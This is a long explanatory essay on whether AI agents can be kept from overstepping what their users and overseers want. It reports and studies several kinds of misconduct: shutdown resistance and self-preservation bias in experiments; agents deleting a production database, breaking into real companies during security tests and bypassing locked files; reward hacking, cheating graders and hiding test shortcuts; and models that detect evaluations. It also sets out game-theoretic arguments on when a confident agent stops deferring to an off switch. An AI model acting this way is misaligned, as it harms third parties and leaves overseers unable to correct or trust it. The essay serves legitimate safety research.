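An agent that does pursue reward could find a way to get it without doing its task. In his talk, Omohundro imagined that the chess robot counts its wins in an internal register. If its goal is to maximize that number, it can increase the number directly instead of playing chess. Researchers call this wireheading, after experiments in which rats with wires in their brains' pleasure centres pressed a button for stimulation and refused food. Omohundro thought designers could avoid it by defining the goal as winning actual games.

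*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) studies an agent that has to learn its goal from observations such as rewards. Suppose a robot tidies an office, and a manager presses a button to send it a reward when the room looks good. The rewards so far could be explained by the tidy room or by the button's signal. The robot could test these explanations by triggering the signal in an untidy room. A reward would rule out the first explanation, but no observation could rule out the second, because every reward reaches the robot through the signal.

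The robot might test the second explanation even if it thinks it unlikely. Suppose it has 1,000 rounds left and gets an average reward of 0.9 per round by tidying, but would get 1 per round by controlling the signal. If it gives the second explanation a 1% chance, trying to control the signal has an expected gain of 0.01 × (1,000 × 0.1) = 1. If the attempt fails, it loses one round's reward, an expected loss of 0.99 × 0.9 = 0.89, so the experiment is just worthwhile. With only 500 rounds left, the expected gain would be 0.5 and the robot would keep tidying.

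For the argument to work, several things have to be true:

- The agent learns its goal from rewards or similar signals and plans to get more of them.
- It is good enough at forming hypotheses to consider that the signal itself is what counts.
- It has no strong built-in bias towards the explanation its designers intended.
- It can test the explanations cheaply compared with what it stands to gain.
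- Its possible actions include some way of controlling the signal.
- It can defeat people who try to stop it, if winning is possible at all.

A system with a few restricted actions doesn't meet the fifth condition, but Towards AI's *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?* notes that internet access could make many more complicated actions possible.

An agent that controls its own reward signal could still have a reason to seek more power, because people might take the signal back. It could always use more resources to make that slightly less likely, like the broom that keeps fetching water for a full cauldron. According to the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, Cohen and colleagues concluded that a sufficiently advanced agent of this type would outcompete people for energy and leave none for growing food. In an article for The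 Decoder, they wrote that deploying one would probably be incompatible with humanity's survival.

Turner's criticism applies here too. A robot trained with rewards might become good at tidying without ever reasoning about where its rewards come from. A language model receives no more reward once its training has ended, so there may be no signal for it to seize. Cohen and colleagues' conclusion is about agents that plan to obtain reward. They discuss several designs meant to avoid the problem, including agents that plan only a short way ahead and agents that imitate people, but they have concerns about each.

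### Experiments on shutting down language models

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes two reasons a language model might resist shutdown, neither of which has much to do with reward. The first, a classic argument, is that pursuing almost any goal leads to instrumental goals. The second is that models learn by imitating text written by people, and may pick up human drives such as self-preservation.

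Early evidence came from questionnaires. Perez and colleagues reported in 2023 that larger models were more likely to give answers that favored keeping their goals, and that more training on human feedback made answers that favored avoiding shutdown more likely. These answers are weak evidence of what a model would do with access to a computer, so later experiments looked at actions.

Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade, a research organisation, gave models tools and a task in an environment with an explicit shutdown mechanism. Some models interfered with the mechanism to finish the task. *Existential Indifference* (2026) reports that, under explicit instructions not to interfere, the highest rate of resistance across models and conditions was 97%, so telling a model to allow shutdown does not always work.

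Migliarini and colleagues (2026) used a test called TBSP to look for bias in how a model reasons about its own replacement. The model decides whether to go ahead with a software upgrade, once as the system already in use and once as the candidate that would replace it. It shows self-preservation bias if it invents drawbacks to switching when it would be replaced, but dismisses equivalent drawbacks when it would be the replacement. Swapping the roles helps separate this bias from ordinary caution about upgrades, since a merely cautious model should object in both roles.

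Potter and colleagues (2026) investigated cases in which models acted to preserve another model. This behavior is harder to explain as an instrumental goal unless the other model was useful for the task. The models may instead have been imitating human loyalty, or they may have learned a habit of objecting to deletions.

Such tests are contrived. Researchers place an off switch within a model's reach and schedule the shutdown for the middle of a job, or ask a model to decide whether it should be replaced. A 97% rate in that setting is weak evidence of how often a model would interfere with its user's control during ordinary work. The incidents of 2026 are better evidence of that. The tests are still useful for checking whether a safeguard works under pressure.

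The motive is harder to establish than the behaviour. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) describes an experiment in which a small language model chooses between KEEP and STOP in invented shutdown scenarios, and cautions that choosing KEEP does not demonstrate a self-preservation objective, motive or intention. The same caution applies to Palisade's result. A model that disables a shutdown mechanism might be protecting itself, or it might have learned in training to remove obstacles to finishing a task. If the second explanation is right, the resistance should disappear once the task is done, so comparing finished and unfinished tasks would help distinguish the two explanations. Someone trying to stop the model halfway through a task would face the same problem in either case.

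Artificial tests could also make models look safer than they are. Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that models can detect when someone is evaluating them and adjust their behaviour. A model may comply with a shutdown instruction only because it recognises the test, so a low rate of resistance can be as hard to interpret as a high one.

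## How often do today's agents do what the user did not want?

The incidents of 2026 happened to real companies, whereas researchers invented the situations in the shutdown tests. In April, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. The company's founder, Jer Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the same command had erased the backups. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, had been doing a routine task in a staging environment, a separate copy of a system where developers try out changes. The deletion caused a 30-hour outage, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026).

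TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* (2026) reports that Crane blamed the systems around the model more than the model itself. Railway, the company that hosted the data, let a single command wipe it without asking for confirmation and kept the backups in the same place. The agent also had access beyond the staging environment. 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (2026) reports that Railway also keeps disaster backups and restored the data within 30 minutes of its chief executive contacting Crane. Wiener had warned about machines that act too fast or too irrevocably for people to interrupt. This agent acted too fast, and the loss would have been permanent if Railway had not kept another copy.

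### Break-ins during security tests

On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during an internal test. The test, ExploitGym, measures hacking ability by having agents exploit software flaws to retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI wanted the agents to work without internet access, but they got online and searched other companies' systems for the answers. OpenAI had left its deployment safeguards off to measure the most that the models could do.

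OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an unreleased research model. The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers, took a limited amount of private data, and obtained credentials for the company's messaging platform. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data or its products.

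The agents kept trying tasks they could not finish. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another during the incident were among those 198. Most of the agents had already got the correct flag by cheating, but they kept attacking Hugging Face because they had concluded from the test's public documentation that the grader also checked how they had found the flag. OpenAI's version of the grader didn't check this, so the rest of the intrusion could not have raised their scores.

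Some agents stopped working on their own tasks and gathered access and credentials that might help the group. This resembles the pursuit of instrumental goals Omohundro predicted, although the agents were after test answers, not their own survival. Other agents refused to take part, and one wrote in its reasoning that the intrusion was "clearly unethical".

OpenAI later tested how readily a model compromises infrastructure while attempting ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual harness and instructions. The incident, which OpenAI called a "warning shot", is therefore weak evidence of how often ordinary users will see such behaviour. It is much stronger evidence of what current agents can do to a third party without anyone directing them to.

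The disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 evaluation runs in which its model Claude could have reached the internet. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents, spread over six runs, in which Claude gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations. Each task was to break into a fictional target and retrieve a flag. Claude was told in its prompt that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the internet was available because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a contractor. The usual safeguards against misuse were also off in these tests.

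The three incidents involved different versions of Claude:

- **Opus 4.7** could not reach its fictional target and attacked a real company with the same name. Over four runs it took credentials and got into a database containing several hundred rows of live data. In every run it eventually recognised that the company was real, and carried on.
- **Mythos 5** published malicious software on a public registry, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, whose credentials Claude captured and used to get further in. Early on, Claude had written that this would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, but it then talked itself into believing that it was still in a simulation.
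- **An unreleased research model** scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it found evidence that the target was real.

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. This rate doesn't apply to everyday use, because in these tests the model had instructions to attack something, which most users never give. The affected organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed the intrusions, so other such incidents may have gone unrecorded.

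Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and saw no evidence of a model pursuing a goal of its own. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also named two alignment failures. One was motivated reasoning, in which the models may have interpreted signs that they were on the real internet in ways that let them keep believing they were in a simulation. The other was recklessness, a willingness to cause harm to complete a narrow task.

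The company suspected that flaws in training had contributed, so it trained a model on 80 tasks that rewarded cheating or could have rewarded it. In simulations, that model broke out of its test environment and attacked other companies' systems. Anthropic's public models did not misbehave to the same degree. A model that learns to cheat on tasks scored by a bad proxy may therefore become reckless on other tasks.

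### The Genie coefficient

Incidents like these attract attention because they are extreme, and nobody knows how many uneventful runs there are for each one. Schneier and Raghavan proposed a "Genie coefficient" that would give a rate by measuring the gap between what a user asked an agent to do and what the agent did. The name is a pun on the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality.

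They would score literal misreadings and harmful ways of reaching the right goal, both separately and together. An agent asked to deal with spam calls might misread the request and change the user's phone number. Asked for a concert ticket, it might get one by posing as millions of buyers and crowding everyone else out of the queue. Raghavan and Schneier also mention a case from August in which an agent got its user into a full gym class by cancelling other people's reservations. The scores would exclude plain mistakes, such as fetching the second quarter's figures instead of the third's, and cases in which an outsider tricks the agent.

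The standard is what a reasonable person would have taken the request to mean, so scoring needs human judgment. Schneier and Raghavan would weight each failure by the harm it would cause. Suppose one agent rearranges its user's folders uninvited in ten runs out of 100, and another deletes a company's records in one run out of 100. By a simple count, the first agent would look ten times worse. Schneier and Raghavan would also run each model in several harnesses to see which limits work, and include some tasks that an agent cannot complete honestly. ExploitGym may have included such tasks by accident.

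The score has to account for whether the agent does the job, because an agent that refused every request, or answered each one with another question, would never overstep but would be useless. Schneier and Raghavan give no formula for combining these factors and expect the first versions of the score to be crude.

*The Genie Problem* (EHO Musings, 2026) argues that the proposal focuses on the wrong fault. It attributes surprising behaviour to giving an agent too much authority and not monitoring how the agent uses it, and says a benchmark should measure whether the agent seeks approval before a consequential step. The PocketOS deletion supports this, because requiring a confirmation that only a person could give would have stopped the command, however the agent understood its task. But *The Genie Problem* concedes that consequential decisions are hard to separate from harmless ones. Someone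 has to decide which steps a user would want to hear about, and that again requires a view of what is reasonable.

Readers of the essay raised other objections. Schneier and Raghavan want courts to be able to hold users responsible only for the plain meaning of their requests. Chris Heinz replied that people who choose a technology they know to be unreliable should answer for the results, like a company that builds a bridge with weak steel. Another reader doubted that testing could cover enough of the situations an agent might meet, and expected models to recognise the tests. A public score would also give AI companies a new target, and by Goodhart's law it could then become a less reliable measure.

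### Counting overreach on ordinary tasks

Schneier and Raghavan wrote in *Measuring the Tendency of AI Agents to Go Rogue* that nothing yet scored whether a system does what its user meant. But researchers had begun to measure part of this by May. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) describes a test in which four coding agents got the same request to tidy up, and three destroyed an old configuration file. *SNARE* (2026) then tested for 24 kinds of overeager behaviour across 10,000 runs.

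In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) extended the idea beyond coding to office work, travel, healthcare and other areas. Their benchmark, AuthorizationBench, starts from 44 documented cases in which an agent exceeded its instructions. For each case, they wrote down the user's request, what would count as completing it, and which actions the user had not authorised. They then varied these cases to create 286 tasks. The tasks run in a simulated environment where both the authorised and forbidden routes are open, and a simulated user answers any questions the agent asks.

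In one task, the user asks the agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum. One agent posted sensitive code in a forum reply from the user's account, then reported the correct fix. A test that measured only task completion would have counted that run as a success.

Zhang and colleagues tested four models at two levels of reasoning effort in three harnesses, for a total of 24 combinations and 6,864 runs. Agents acted outside their authorisation in 19.2% of the runs, with rates for individual combinations ranging from 10.5% to 26.6%. They overstepped slightly less often when the unauthorised action would cause direct harm (17.9%) than when it would not (20.8%), but that difference could be due to chance. Ordinary pressures in the task led to more overreach (23.5%) than malicious instructions planted by an outsider (17.6%).

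Zhang and colleagues built every task in the benchmark around an action that had tempted an agent before. An ordinary request may contain no such temptation, so the benchmark does not show that one in five everyday requests goes wrong. Over a third of the overreach came from tasks in which the unauthorised action, such as reacting to the user's own post, did no direct harm to safety or privacy. But they counted only the forbidden actions they had listed in advance, so they would have missed any others.

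Agents overstepped in 14.0% of the runs in which they consulted the user before finishing, and in 21.6% of the others. Asking may have prevented some of the overreach, since the simulated user refused any unauthorised proposal. Agents may also have already been behaving cautiously in the runs where they asked.

In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) tried to make their tests harder for models to recognise. They took 100 real coding sessions, cut each one off partway and had another AI model continue it in the user's place. The model under test then took over as the coding agent. They steered the sessions towards three situations and tested three models, for 900 audits in total. No model stated outright that it was in a test, and only five audits contained any suspicion of it.

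| Situation | What counted as overreach | Share of sessions, by model |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's login fails, and a colleague's is within reach | Using the colleague's login | 1–6% |
| The user asks only "how" and "why" questions | Changing files | 6–31% |
| A file the agent needs to edit is locked | Unlocking it or getting round the lock | 87–94% |

The situation mattered far more than the model. A separate scale from 1 to 10 rated how far the agent exceeded its mandate and with what consequences. The models averaged between 1.4 and 1.5, and about seven sessions in ten got the lowest score. Most of the overreach was mild. When a human reviewer checked ten of the verdicts on question-only sessions, three of the disputed changes had affected only comments or documents. Some sessions gave the agent no opportunity to overstep, so the low rate for borrowed logins may be an underestimate.

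An agent might reasonably take a locked file for a fault to fix, so Lim and Neo repeated that test with a written rule against editing locked files or changing their permissions. GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped getting around the lock entirely. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, still broke the rule in 13 of 100 sessions. In one of them it acknowledged the rule and then wrote, "I need to work around it."

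Agents can also fail by doing too little. *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026) tests business agents that have to find out what they are allowed to do. Some exceeded their authority at the first step, and others abandoned legitimate work. Telling the agents which checks to make largely fixed both problems.

### Judging an action and taking it

*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) compares what models say about asking permission with what they do. Each of its 156 short scenarios has an instruction, some context and a proposed action. A model can choose to act, ask for permission, ask for missing information or refuse. Ninety-six of the scenarios form 48 matched pairs, and the two scenarios in each pair differ in one feature: whether the user requested the action, how much is at stake, whether anyone can undo the action, or who will see it. In one pair, the same calendar change follows either a request to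 move a meeting or a request to check for conflicts and report back.

Pochampally tested ten models as judges of the proposed actions, then gave them 48 of the scenarios as tasks to carry out with simulated tools. Every model asked the user less often when acting than when judging. The largest reported drop was for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which asked in 47.5% of its judgments but only 4.2% of its attempts.

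The drop does not directly measure overreach. When the models were acting, they no longer saw the proposed action and could choose another that needed no permission. The prompt also no longer mentioned permission. Pochampally could not tell which of these changes caused the drop. Still, the result means that a model's answers about when it would ask permission are poor evidence of when it will. The early questionnaires about shutdown had the same weakness.

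Three of the models also took a test in which written rules determined whether they should act or ask. They chose correctly 97.3% to 100% of the time, and their only errors were asking unnecessary questions. These rules governed only that one choice, whereas the rule that Kimi K3 broke was blocking it from finishing a task. Explicit rules seem to work well when following them hardly interferes with the agent's task.

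*DelegationBench* also shows that the Genie coefficient, a test based on what a reasonable person would want, has to allow for disagreement among reasonable people. Three computer science students labelled the 156 scenarios, and all three agreed on only 79. When the user had not requested the proposed action, every model became much less willing to take it, but just over half of the students' votes still favoured acting.

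Pochampally also advises against combining such measurements into one number. To show why, he wrote a simple keyword rule. It agreed with the students more often than eight of the ten models did, yet its decision changed in only nine of the 48 pairs. Models can also rank differently on different tests. GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest rate of overreach of any combination in AuthorizationBench, but as a judge in *DelegationBench* it chose to act in 54.8% of the cases where most of the students would not have, the third-highest figure among the ten models.

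### Is overreach becoming more common?

These benchmarks all date from 2026 and use different tasks, so comparing their results does not reveal a trend. Developers have begun to report the problem more openly. Lim and Neo cite Moonshot's warning about Kimi K3's "excessive proactiveness" and OpenAI's report that GPT-5.6 Sol copied access tokens to another machine to restart a stalled job. More reports could result from more overreach or from better monitoring.

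Some evidence points to improvement. The newest of the three Claude models was the only one that stopped once it recognised that its target was real, though Anthropic warns that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison. Schneier and Raghavan expect agents to get better at avoiding genie-like behaviour, as models have got better at resisting planted instructions. However, OpenAI found that its models cheated in more complex ways as they became more capable. Complex cheating also became more frequent during one of the training runs that contributed to the model behind most of the Hugging Face intrusion.

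AuthorizationBench offers little evidence that more capable agents overstep more or less often. The rate of overreach was 19.3% at low reasoning effort and 19.1% at high effort, and combinations that completed more tasks did not overstep more or less often. But three of the four models completed about 95% of the tasks, so the benchmark could show little difference in their ability. Comparing levels of reasoning effort is also not the same as comparing more and less capable models.

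Agents could become more dangerous even if they overstep no more often. None of the incidents of 2026 came close to a catastrophe, but an agent that can break into dozens of servers can do more damage when it oversteps than one that can only rearrange an inbox. If the argument against delegation is right, the harm from each failure will grow with capability, which the percentage of runs that fail doesn't measure. Zhang and colleagues have released their tasks, so researchers could run them on successive generations of models and record how severe each failure is, as well as how many occur.

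## Is the danger built into delegation, or can agents be made safe?

The agents that overstepped in 2026 often understood what people wanted. Kimi K3 acknowledged the rule against unlocking files in the same session in which it broke it, and Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company and carried on. In many genie stories, the servant grants the literal wish without understanding its purpose, but language models mostly do understand the purpose of a request. Asked how to get someone's mother out of a burning building, a model will suggest calling the fire brigade, not blowing up the gas main. Some people conclude that the case against delegation rested on a mistake, because it expected machines to be bad at understanding what people want, which turned out to be fairly easy.

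### Does the genie know, and does it care?

Richard Loosemore, a critic of MIRI's arguments, raised this objection before today's language models existed. He argued that a machine unable to tell human pleasure from a permanent dopamine drip would be too confused about the world to become powerful, and that any machine clever enough to be dangerous would also know what its makers had meant.

Rob Bensinger of MIRI answered in 2013 with the essay "The genie knows, but doesn't care". He imagines asking a superintelligence to fulfil his values and ending up in a heap of ashes. The genie understood the wish, had the power to grant it and meant him no harm, but it was pursuing something else. A system's knowledge helps it reach its goal, but learning that its makers wanted a different goal gives it no reason to switch.

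Bensinger objects to the natural remedy of telling the machine to do what its makers mean. People have to give that instruction to an early version of the system, which doesn't yet understand it, so they must translate "what we mean" into some criterion the early version can apply. If the criterion is slightly wrong, the system keeps pursuing it as it grows more intelligent, even after it can recognize the error, because the criterion gives it no reason to fix the mistake.

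Language models could follow ordinary requests well before anyone had built a superintelligence. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Barnett (2023) argued that MIRI should therefore expect alignment, the task of getting AI to do what people want, to be easier than it had thought. He focused on the task of producing a function that rates any outcome as people would, in a form they can inspect and connect to a machine. This does not require a system that cares about human values, but it takes more than one that understands them, because such a system might lie about them or stay silent. GPT-4 answered questions about good and bad outcomes nearly as well as an average person, and it generally did what its users intended. Barnett did not claim that MIRI had expected a superintelligence to misunderstand people.

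MIRI had treated that task as hard. In a 2017 talk, MIRI researcher Nate Soares called *Fantasia*'s overflowing cauldron a fairly realistic depiction of AI. Barnett concluded that one of two hard problems had turned out easier than MIRI expected. He left the other, getting a machine to care about the ratings, unsolved.

Yudkowsky replied that he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people would approve of. He wrote that the complexity of human values matters because something that complicated has to get into the machine's preferences, which is a different and much harder job than getting it into the machine's predictions. He compared better prediction to smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine. Another commenter pointed out that "ask GPT what's good" is a very short program, but so is "dial a random phone number and ask whoever answers", and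 neither makes a machine follow the advice.

A defender of Barnett thought the telephone was a bad comparison because a stranger on the phone lacks the context and thinks more slowly than the machine, while a language model can be part of the machine and share its information. This reply matters for today's agents because the same network models the user's wishes and picks the actions. One commenter asked how anyone could know that GPT-4 only predicts human preferences and does not have them, and nobody in the exchange had a test to settle it.

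Barnett is right that literal-mindedness is no longer the main thing to fear from a vague request. But his substitute for a written-out morality, a judge as good as an average person, has a weakness if someone connects it to a strong optimiser. Such a judge makes some mistakes, and a search for the highest rating will tend to find them, as it does with other proxies. The judge may be reliable about ordinary outcomes and still be wrong about the strange ones that the search turns up.

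### From knowing to aiming to holding firm

An agent can know what its user wants without trying to achieve it, or can try most of the time but give up under pressure. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who directs the Future of Life Institute, draws a similar distinction in the essay *Keep the Future Human* between understanding what people want, regularly acting on it, and "genuinely" caring. By caring he means that people have strong enough grounds to trust the system with their lives, not that the system has emotions.

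The evidence on whether models aim at what their users want is mixed. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes how Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated on programming tasks. The model sometimes returned the values a test expected instead of solving the problem, and users reported that it hid these shortcuts in other files. If those reports are right, the model had some grasp that the users wanted something else.

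Yudkowsky and Soares blame the way companies make these systems. Developers reward results rather than writing the behaviour they want into a model, so they also reward any cheating they fail to catch. Another page from the site, *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, compares this to evolution. Squirrels hoard nuts because those that did so survived the winter more often, and a squirrel can feel the urge without knowing anything about winter or genes. A trained system might likewise acquire drives that worked in training but lead to different results afterwards.

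On a page of the book's website about human training data, Yudkowsky and Soares agree that training on human writing helps, but not by much, because caring in exactly the right way is a narrow target. They compare this to monkeys at typewriters, which are far more likely to produce the first act of *Hamlet* than all of Shakespeare but will still never do it. The comparison is weak because monkeys type at random, while developers repeatedly correct a model towards behaviour people like. How closely a system must share human values also depends on its job. As Christiano argued about task-directed systems, a machine that carries out errands and accepts correction may need much less than a full set of human values.

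In a reply to Barnett, the researcher Vojta Kovařík granted that current models care about people's preferences, but he doubted that more powerful ones would do so robustly. By this he meant without competing concerns, in unfamiliar situations, and under much heavier optimisation. He said he would become more optimistic if developers could, without extra filters, build models that users cannot talk out of their rules. The locked-file tests support his worry on a small scale, since Kimi K3 sometimes broke a written rule that the other two models always followed.

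### A machine that is unsure what people want

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has proposed building machines that lack a fixed goal to defend. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) lists his three principles: the machine's only objective is to realise human preferences, it starts out uncertain what they are, and its information about them comes ultimately from what people do. Such a machine would have a reason to let people stop it, because their wish to stop it is evidence that it is about to do something they don't want.

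*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) shows when that reason is strong enough. Suppose a robot is considering an action that has a 70% chance of being worth +10 to its owner and a 30% chance of being worth −20. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the owner decide whether to press the off switch.

- Acting at once is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 on average.
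- Switching itself off is worth 0.
- Letting the owner decide is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, if she knows whether the action is good. She allows it in the good case and presses the switch in the bad one.

The robot cares only about the owner's benefit, so it waits. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if the human always chooses correctly, waiting is never worse than acting or switching off, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could either help or harm. Waiting beats the next best option by the expected good lost by switching off or the expected harm risked by acting, whichever is smaller. Here those amounts are 7 and 6, so the advantage is 6.

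That benefit shrinks as the robot grows more confident. The last column below assumes the owner makes the wrong decision equally often in the good case and the bad one.

| Confidence that the action is good | Act at once | Let an informed owner decide | Benefit of waiting | Error rate that cancels the benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 | 7 | 6 | 46% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 2 | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 0.2 | 2% |
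| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0% |

A robot that is 70% confident should defer even to an owner who is wrong two times in five. At 99% confidence it should override an owner who is wrong more than about one time in fifty, and a robot that is certain has nothing to learn from being stopped. The example assumes that waiting does not reduce the owner's payoff. If a delay reduced it by 0.3, the robot that is 99% confident would go ahead even if the owner were never wrong.

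For a robot whose estimate of the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the benefit of waiting as

Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C)

Here π is the probability that the human lets the action go ahead, and π′ is how steeply that probability rises with the action's true value. C is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term grows when the robot is unsure and the human's choices reflect what is good for her. The second is the loss the robot would expect if it were switched off at random. In the paper's example of a case where the second term is larger, a driverless car is taking a toddler to preschool. The car has a fairly accurate estimate of what it should do and the toddler doesn't, so nobody would want the child to have an off switch.

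*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the solution to any belief the robot might hold and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. Powerful systems remain a problem because a machine that knows more than its overseers will tend to be confident and to see them as error-prone, which together remove its reason to defer.

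Designers can't avoid this problem by making the machine doubt everything. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence it has. Extra doubt makes it more willing to wait but less useful, and its usefulness falls faster when it has more actions to choose from, as capable agents do.

MIRI raised a deeper objection, which it calls the problem of fully updated deference. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates it with an AI that tries to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. The AI is uncertain about the colour but not about the paperclips, so it would not treat people's protests against paperclips as evidence. Uncertainty helps only if the designers make the AI uncertain about the right things, and once the AI has learned all it expects to learn from people,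 it has no further reason to listen to them.

If the machine has learned people's preferences correctly by then, its confidence may do little harm. But people might know a fact about the world that it has missed, which is one reason Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give for keeping an off switch. They also note that their robot can learn about its goal only from the human's decision. A robot that had other ways to learn about its goal might disable the switch, use them, and then decide for itself.

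*The Veto Variable* (2026) applies similar reasoning to an agent that already has the right goal. Suppose the agent wants people to flourish but believes that their interventions would neither inform it nor correct its errors. It has no reason to harm anyone, yet it would still gain by making an intervention less likely. It could do this gently, for instance by leaving people a formal veto that they can never effectively use. So an agent can care about people and still not stay under their control.

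### Choosing at random among good plans

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed changing how an agent optimises rather than what goal it is given. MIRI's *New paper: "Quantilizers"* (2015) introduces the idea with a machine told to make money on the stock market, which might cause a crash because nobody included crashes in its objective. A quantilizer takes a set of ordinary plans, such as those human traders actually make, ranks them by expected profit and picks one at random from the top fraction q, instead of looking for the most profitable plan.

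No plan becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was among the ordinary plans. The expected harm from whatever the objective left out is therefore at most 1/q times the ordinary level, even if nobody knows what was omitted. With q = 10%, that harm is at most ten times the usual level on average.

Suppose there are 10,000 equally common plans, one of which would cause a crash costing society £1 billion. Choosing a plan at random then has an expected cost of £100,000. Suppose also that the plans' expected profits follow a bell curve with an average of £100 and a standard deviation of £15. In the worst case, the disastrous plan is also the most profitable.

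| How the machine chooses | Average expected profit | Chance of the crash | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any ordinary plan | £100 | 1 in 10,000 | £100,000 |
| Random plan from the top 10% | about £126 | 1 in 1,000 | £1 million |
| Random plan from the top 1% | about £140 | 1 in 100 | £10 million |
| The single best plan | about £158 | Certain | £1 billion |

The quantilizer at 10% gets a little under half of the extra profit available and cuts the expected cost of the crash to a thousandth of the maximiser's. It is still ten times as dangerous as an ordinary trader, so its safety depends on the behaviour it starts from. *When to use quantilization* gives a reason to trust that behaviour. Even if people leave some failures out of an objective, they should remember to include the mistakes they often make themselves.

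The sacrifice in performance is much greater when people use a machine to find something no person would try. If one in a million ordinary plans contains a cure for a disease, a quantilizer with q set to 10% finds it once in 100,000 attempts. Lowering q helps, but *Embedded Agency* warns that this seems to improve performance while raising the risk, until the system fails, possibly suddenly. People would have to choose q without a good estimate of how much harm their ordinary plans can do.

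Long tasks also make quantilizers riskier. If a quantilizer samples afresh from the top 10% of actions at every step, a disaster that needs three particular steps could become 1,000 times as likely as it would be without that selection. The quantilizer would have to sample whole plans to keep the factor at ten. *Embedded Agency* adds that a quantilizer has no special reason to keep quantilizing when it improves itself or builds other agents. In a discussion in the research organisation Forethought's newsletter, a participant called training a quantilizer an open problem.

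### Training on written principles

AI companies mostly rely on a more direct method. They write down how a model should behave and train it to comply. In the version Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model uses written principles to criticise and rewrite its own answers, then learns from the revisions and from an AI system's judgments of which answers follow the principles best. OpenAI publishes similar principles in its Model Spec. In its current principles, Anthropic asks Claude not to undermine legitimate human oversight, even when Claude is confident in its reasoning. If the training works, a model that is 99% confident in its reasoning would still accept a shutdown, where Russell's robot might refuse one.

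The method still relies on a proxy, because the developer can reward only answers that appear to follow the principles. A model also has to recognise when a principle applies. In Anthropic's security tests, Mythos 5 broke a principle it could state because it misjudged whether it was on the real internet. Written rules still help considerably, as they did with the two models that stopped unlocking files, but the incidents show that the method's success depends on judgments the model makes where its overseers cannot see them.

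### The strong claim

Aguirre's essay *Control Inversion* (2025) argues that no method on its present course will keep superintelligent agents under control. He defines control by what people must be able to do. They must be able to understand the system, change its goals, set limits on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. He then gives three arguments that people would lose these abilities:

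- **Conflict:** control sets people against a system that is faster and better at strategy than they are, and they would eventually lose.
- **Mismatch:** even a perfectly aligned system would think too fast and too deeply for people's supervision to mean much.
- **Competition:** companies and countries in a race have strong reasons to delegate more and to skimp on safeguards.

The mismatch argument is the most distinctive, because it applies even to a loyal agent. Aguirre asks readers to imagine a chief executive who experiences time at one-fiftieth of the company's speed, so that a year of the company's work passes in about a week of the executive's life. Even entirely devoted staff would have to settle most things without waiting for an answer, and the executive would end up approving summaries of decisions they made long before.

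In the Clearer Thinking interview *AI: Autonomous or controllable? Pick one* (2025), Aguirre said autonomy and control are "almost antithetical", since autonomy means acting without human input and control requires it. He also distinguished being safe from being in control, since parents try hard to keep their children safe but the children do not control them. He thinks people could survive a superintelligence only if it were aligned with them as parents are with their children, and he doubts that anyone knows how to build one that is.

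Aguirre's *Control Inversion* allows that developers might in principle achieve control with formally verified systems, whose behaviour they can prove mathematically to stay within limits, if they expanded the systems' abilities slowly and with extreme care. That would require a near-complete reversal of current practice. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, covered the essay in his newsletter Import AI (2025) and likened reading such papers to watching a film in which people disbelieve the scientists until it is almost too late.

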